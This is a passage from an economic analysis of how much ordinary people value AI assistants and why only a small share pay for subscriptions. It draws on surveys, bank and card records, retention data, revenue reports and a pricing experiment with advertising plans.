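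The surveys' median supports Krugman if "little value" means that the typical user would not miss an assistant much. The median price for going a month without any AI tools was $11.48, well below the $20 a month that a standard plan for just one of them costs. This measure also tends to give higher figures than willingness to pay. Even so, the median comes to $138 a year, about as much as people wanted for giving up Wikipedia.

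The mean is strong evidence against the claim that assistants have little total value to ordinary people, even though its exact size is unreliable. If we assume that every valuation above $100 a month is exaggerated and count it as $100, the mean is about $38.50. The surplus is still about $53 billion a year, more than three times the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. The total could be small only if most of the people who refused $20 or $50 to give up access were wrong about what they would lose.

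If about 44% of users would want more than $20 to give up AI tools for a month, then some 51 million people in the United States value the tools that highly. Few of these people pay $20 a month for a plan, since they can keep most of that value with a free version.

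## Who pays for a subscription, and why most users do not

In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Subscribers therefore equalled about 5.6% of weekly users. On 2 December OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, a ratio of about 8.3%.

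These two shares aren't comparable because, as Faisal points out, the December figure includes business plans. In February OpenAI counted its 9 million paying business users separately, and including them raises that month's share to 6.6%. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are business seats. If business seats doubled to 18 million by December, individual subscribers made up 6.8% of weekly users that month. Their share would have stayed at 5.6% only if business seats had grown to about 33 million. Whatever the split, more than nine in ten weekly users don't have a paid plan.

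The share of ChatGPT users who pay has grown faster than OpenAI once expected. According to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, and OpenAI forecast 8.5% by 2030. But some of the newer subscribers pay much less than $20. According to Muppidi, in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, the company was relying on its cheap plan for most of the increase in subscribers. The total counts a subscriber in India who pays about $4 for Go the same as an American who pays $200 for Pro.

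### Why published shares run from 2% to 25%

Payment records suggest that few Americans pay for AI services. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's households were paying for AI services in February. At another large US bank the share was 2%, according to PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026). Consumer Edge, which analyses card spending, puts the share between 2.4% and 5% of cardholders, depending on income.

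Surveys find that a much higher share of people pay. The market research company Parks Associates found that 22% of consumers in US households with internet access said they used a paid version of a generative AI tool. In one of the online experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026), 16% of participants were subscribers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users what they would want in return for giving up access, and about 25% of those users were subscribers.

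| Source | Date | Paying share | Group counted | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNC | Early 2026 | 2% | The bank's households | Misses plans that employers or other banks' cards pay for |
| Bank of America Institute | February 2026 | 3% | The bank's households | Same gaps, but may include AI services other than assistants |
| Consumer Edge | Early 2026 | 2.4–5% | US cardholders, by income | Misses plans that employers pay for |
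| OpenAI | February 2026 | 5.6% | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | Misses business seats and other assistants |
| Faisal | December 2026 | 8.3% | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | Includes business seats |
| Rosendo-Rios and Shukla | Published 2026 | 16% | 306 Americans on a paid survey site | Such people may use AI more than most |
| Parks Associates | Spring 2026 | 22% | Consumers in US internet households | Includes some plans that employers pay for |
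| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | March 2026 | 25% | US users of AI tools on a paid survey site | Leaves out non-users and includes plans that employers pay for |

The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. Bank of America counts all its households, including those where nobody uses AI, while OpenAI counts only users. About half of American adults use a chatbot, so if 3% of Americans pay, roughly 6% of users do, which is close to the share of OpenAI's users worldwide who paid in February.

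The same adjustment raises the survey figures further. Parks Associates found that 63% of consumers used generative AI, so its 22% amounts to about 35% of users, nearly six times the share that the bank records imply. Much of this gap may come from people who use a paid plan without having bought one. For example, one member of a couple might have Microsoft's Copilot through work, while the other got Gemini with extra storage for family photos. Both could truthfully say they use a paid version, but their bank would see at most a payment to Google, which it might not recognise as spending on AI. Banks may also fail to recognise a ChatGPT subscription bought through a phone's app store.

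Bank records can also overcount chatbot subscribers. Bank of America counts AI features within broader applications as AI services, so its 3% probably includes some products that aren't chatbots. That might explain why it found only 38% more paying households in February than the 2024 average, while PNC and Consumer Edge both saw the paying share at least double within a year.

The card and bank records are better evidence of what ordinary people buy for themselves. They suggest that between 2% and 5% of American households were paying for a subscription in early 2026. The number has probably risen since. Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) reports that spending on reading and information subscriptions grew by 61% among the bank's youngest adult customers in the year to July, but that category includes newspapers, magazines and audiobooks as well as AI.

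### What subscribers spend and how long they stay

The typical paying household in Bank of America's data spent $20 in February, the price of one standard plan. About 60% spent $20 or less, and 7% spent more than $100. The share spending between $21 and $40 had grown by half since 2024, perhaps because more households now pay for two assistants.

Kirby Plessas, a self-described technophile interviewed by Michigan Public (2026), pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini together. She uses them to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes, and once used them to diagnose a fault in a wine cooler's circuit board. She thinks free AI is good enough for most people.

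Income makes a large difference. In January, 3.0% of households in the top third by income had a subscription, compared with 1.3% in the middle third and 0.6% in the bottom third, according to PNC's February edition. Two people may both think a $20 plan is worth $25 a month, but one can easily afford it while the other needs the $20 for food. Well-paid people are also more likely to have jobs that introduce them to AI, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of price alone. Age mattered less, with subscription rates between 2.3% and 2.5% for every generation except baby boomers, of whom 0.5% subscribed.

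People who do subscribe tend to stay. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Of the 40,857 who weren't also paying for Claude, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. That means about 3.6% left each month, and at a constant rate the average subscription would last more than two years. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* found similar retention in card data, with 89% of ChatGPT's paying customers remaining after one quarter and 74% after three. Most other AI tools kept between 20% and 40% after three quarters.

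The true figures may be somewhat lower, since YipitData can miss cancellations and some people who stay have forgotten to cancel. One widely quoted figure, however, makes subscriptions look shorter than they are. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives the average length of a subscription as seven months, based on PNC's data, but PNC measured how many consecutive months current subscribers had paid so far. The number of subscribing households had more than doubled in a year, so most of them couldn't have been paying for more than a year.

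Some people who stop paying for ChatGPT keep paying for another assistant. YipitData also followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Six months later, 24.7% were paying only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT, and the published shares imply that 3% had dropped both. Claude's paying customers in the United States grew by about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

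ChatGPT still had far more paying users than Gemini or Claude at the start of the year. The website Aigazine, which credits YipitData, lists 13 to 14 million for ChatGPT, around 3 million for Gemini and nearly 2 million for Claude. OpenAI's own total was several times higher, so these numbers presumably cover only part of the world. They are more useful for comparing the three assistants than for estimating how many subscribers each one has.

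High retention suggests that most subscribers do not soon find the errors intolerable, since a dissatisfied subscriber can cancel after a month and lose only $20. But subscribers are the people who expected the most from a paid plan, so their retention is weak evidence about everyone else.

### OpenAI's flat revenue in late 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources and relayed in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

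*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, adds that neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Forlini describes a public complaint from a tester who preferred a rival's model for programming, which isn't what most households want an assistant for.

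Two months of flat revenue don't show that ordinary people have stopped subscribing. Annualized revenue is income from a short period scaled up to a year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates this. The total also includes revenue from businesses and software developers. If all 100 million subscribers paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, so a large part of the $50 billion must come from more expensive plans and other products. Revenue can also stay flat while the number of subscribers rises, if enough of them choose the $8 plan.

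Advertising earns OpenAI some money from people who never subscribe, though not much so far. 박 puts annualized revenue from ChatGPT ads at $3 billion, or about $2.50 a year per weekly user, while a Plus subscriber pays nearly a hundred times as much.

### What a paid plan has to add

A user has reason to subscribe to a paid plan only if what it adds to the free version is worth at least its price. Suppose a paid plan is worth $40 a month to someone and the best free version is worth $36. The plan adds $4, so this person wouldn't buy it at $20, or even at $8.

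The table shows how the same person's decision would change with the products on offer.

| Situation | Value of paid plan | Value of best free option | Extra value | Buys at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | $36 | $4 | No |
| Free versions become much worse | $40 | $16 | $24 | Yes |
| Paid plan gains a useful new feature | $60 | $36 | $24 | Yes |
| Free versions gain the feature too | $60 | $56 | $4 | No |
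| Employer provides the paid plan | $40 | $40 | $0 | No |

In the second row, the person starts paying because assistants have become less useful to them. In the fourth row, the person pays nothing, though they get more from an assistant than in any other row except the third.

Someone who reaches the limit on Claude's free version can switch to Gemini's instead of subscribing, and the free versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT together may cover nearly everything they want to do. If OpenAI made ChatGPT's free version worse to win subscribers, some users would switch to Google. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, told CBS News that he expects free versions to remain for now because the companies are competing for market share. He also wondered whether they would raise prices later and how that would affect adoption.

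The value of a subscription depends mostly on how much someone uses an assistant. Paid plans offer higher limits on messages and files, faster responses, stronger models and newer features. Higher limits don't help someone who never reaches the free ones, and a stronger model helps only with questions that the free model handles badly.

OpenAI's Dots are a recent attempt to offer something that free users don't have. The price of the cheapest personal plan that includes them fell from $100 to $20 a month in about nine weeks. If running an agent keeps getting cheaper, competition could lead companies to include agents in their free versions, as in the fourth row of the table. That may take a while, because an agent that works all day needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers a few questions. Parks Associates notes that companies increasingly set prices by how much computing a customer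 uses.

When a chatbot is sold in a bundle, most of the extra value can come from the other products. If someone values Gemini's paid features at $4 a month, and the storage and YouTube subscription in Google AI Pro at another $17, they will buy the plan at $19.99 because it adds $21 of value.

Work accounts, by contrast, reduce the number of subscriptions that appear in household records. An employee with a good assistant at work has less reason to buy one, particularly if the employer allows some personal use. OpenAI counted 9 million business users in February, a small number compared with its 900 million weekly users, but they are probably among the people most likely to have paid for a subscription themselves otherwise.

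### An experiment with an advertising plan

If most free users want more than the free version offers but won't pay $20 for it, they should be willing to accept a better version in exchange for something other than money. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla tested this in an experiment with 306 Americans, one of whom they later excluded for misunderstanding the options.

Participants imagined using ChatGPT and typed in a search. They then read that ChatGPT was changing its plans and were asked which one they would prefer "if no other constraint was involved". The free plan had an older model with limited abilities, and the $20-a-month subscription had the latest model with full abilities. Neither showed advertisements. Some participants saw only these two plans. The rest also saw a third plan, which was free and had the latest model with full abilities, but showed advertisements at regular intervals.

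| Participants | Chose free plan | Chose advertising plan | Chose $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 free users, two plans | 80% | – | 20% |
| 192 free users, three plans | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| 16 subscribers, two plans | 12% | – | 88% |
| 33 subscribers, three plans | 6% | 55% | 39% |

When free users could choose among three plans, 80% wanted the better model, either with advertisements or by subscription. When they had only two plans to choose from, 20% were willing to pay $20 a month for it. Since the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this suggests that for roughly 60% of free users, the better model was worth more than the annoyance of advertisements but less than $20 a month. In a count of subscribers, these people would look the same as those who did not want the better model at all.

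The subscribers' answers fit the same explanation. More than half of those who saw the advertising plan preferred it to the subscription, so avoiding advertisements was apparently worth less than $20 to them. That share is very uncertain because it is based on only 33 people.

A second experiment, with 302 people, gave less clear results. It added a fourth plan, at $10 a month with some advertisements, and asked people to rate how desirable each plan was instead of only choosing one. Free users gave the free plan 53 on average and the original advertising plan 54, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the $20 plan 38 and the $10 plan 34. Subscribers gave the $20 plan 72 and no other plan more than 50.

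Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that a second compromise plan still encourages free users to upgrade while deterring subscribers from downgrading. The ratings support the claim about subscribers better than the claim about free users, who no longer favoured the advertising plan. Free users may have liked it less because it now showed an advertisement after every search and gave no access to new features, whereas the version in the first experiment had promised early access.

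Neither advertising plan matches what companies offer. ChatGPT's actual free version can show advertisements without including the strongest model, so its users may put up with advertisements but miss the imagined plan's main benefit. The low rating of the $10 plan also seems to conflict with OpenAI's hopes for Go, which costs $8 and can carry advertisements. People may dislike paying for a service that still shows them advertisements, or they may object in a survey and buy it anyway.

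### Refusing in a survey and not paying in practice

People's stated choices are a poor guide to what they buy. In the first experiment, 13 of the 64 free users who saw two plans chose the $20 subscription, although they had not bought a similar one that was already available. The instruction to ignore other constraints probably led some to disregard their budgets. Others may have chosen it more readily because they would not be charged.

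Hypothetical bids in the PRISM-X study also overstate how many people pay for a chatbot. Only 18% of the bids for access were zero, yet one in twelve ChatGPT users has a paid plan. The free version again explains part of the difference, since the study asked people to bid for a chatbot and not for an upgrade to one they already had.

For several kinds of task, cost was the leading reason people gave for not using AI in the survey of platform choice described earlier. This doesn't show what would change their behaviour, because "too expensive" can mean either that someone can't afford $20 or that they can but think the plan is worth much less.

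A CivicScience poll reported by Bank of America Institute gives the critics more support. From January 2025 to January 2026, CivicScience asked Americans to pick the most practical everyday uses of AI from a list, and in 37% of about 5,300 responses, people answered that none were practical or helpful for them. The most popular choices were summaries of search results and language translation. Both are free in ordinary search engines, so even people who find them helpful have little reason to buy an assistant for them. CivicScience didn't weight the answers to match the population. Because the poll covered the general public, it also doesn't show how many assistant users would refuse a paid plan because they see no use for AI.

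### The comparison with streaming

PNC's 2% is well below the roughly 25% of US consumers who, according to LeBlanc, pay for monthly streaming subscriptions. It is also below the 5% of households that spend money on sports betting apps. AI companies might reply that paid chatbots are less than four years old and that streaming also started small.

The 25% figure seems low given how common streaming is, and may leave out people who get a service through a phone contract or pay with another bank's card. If so, PNC's records probably miss many AI subscriptions for the same reasons. The ratio between the two figures, about twelve to one, is likely to be more accurate than either one.

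Growth so far supports the optimistic side. The share who pay has roughly doubled in a year in two of the American data sets, and most subscribers stay too long to be trying the product for a month out of curiosity. But even if the 2% at PNC doubled twice more, it would reach only 8%, a third of the figure for streaming. Growth also usually slows as a market matures, and the first subscribers were presumably the keenest.

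Someone who wants to watch a particular series usually has to pay the streaming service that owns it, but chatbots have no such exclusive content. A person who cancels ChatGPT Plus can ask the free version or Gemini the same question, and will often get an answer that is good enough. Music streaming is a closer parallel, because Spotify offers most of its songs free with advertisements and charges people to remove the advertisements. This can support a large business even if most listeners never pay.

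The comparison with streaming is therefore weak evidence for or against the critics' argument. If AI subscriptions stay rare, it could be because people don't value assistants or because they are content with the free ones. If AI subscriptions become as common as streaming subscriptions, it might be because companies have cut back the free versions.

### Whether errors and missing accountability stop people from paying

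Critics say most users don't subscribe because people won't pay for answers that may be wrong and that nobody takes responsibility for. Bank of America Institute lists convincing but false answers among the risks to AI adoption, but gives no data linking them to its 3% figure. In the surveys of non-users, many Americans cited doubts about accuracy as a reason for not using chatbots at all, which doesn't explain why people who use the free version don't upgrade.

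For people who do use an assistant, the decision to subscribe again depends on the difference in value between the paid plan and the free version. In the example where the plan is worth $40 and the free version $36, suppose that worries about accountability reduce the value of each by $10. They are now worth $30 and $26, and the difference is still $4. The person is worse off than they would be with an accountable assistant, but their decision about the subscription doesn't change. This is roughly the situation today, since a subscription doesn't include a promise of accuracy.

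Errors in the free model might lead some users to subscribe if the paid model makes fewer of them. In the earlier tax example, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% added $10.80 to the value of an answer. If the free model were 95% accurate and the paid model 99%, two such questions a month would cover a $20 plan. For recipes, the same improvement was worth 24 cents per recipe, so a cook would need 84 recipes a month to justify the price.

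Greater accuracy can persuade users to pay only if they can tell that the paid model is more accurate. When they can't judge an answer even after receiving it, they may discount the company's claims and see less reason to upgrade. Errors and weak accountability could therefore reduce payment by hiding the paid model's advantage, even among people who are happy to use the free version.

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives some idea of how strongly errors affect what people will pay, though it didn't concern subscriptions. Average bids for the diagram tool were only 22% lower after five failures than after one. If errors had as weak an effect on demand for assistants, they would explain only a small part of the gap between the number of people who use ChatGPT every week and the number who pay for it. But a wrong answer about medicine or taxes can do far more harm than a failed diagram,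 which costs the user a few cents.

None of the subscription data show how much errors, as opposed to other reasons, keep people from paying. A company could test this by offering free users the same $20 plan and promising some of them, chosen at random, a refund of the month's fee if the chatbot makes a serious mistake. If users with the promise were much more likely to subscribe, the lack of accountability would be part of the reason people don't pay now. Comparing groups with stricter and looser limits on the free version would show how much the free version affects whether people pay.
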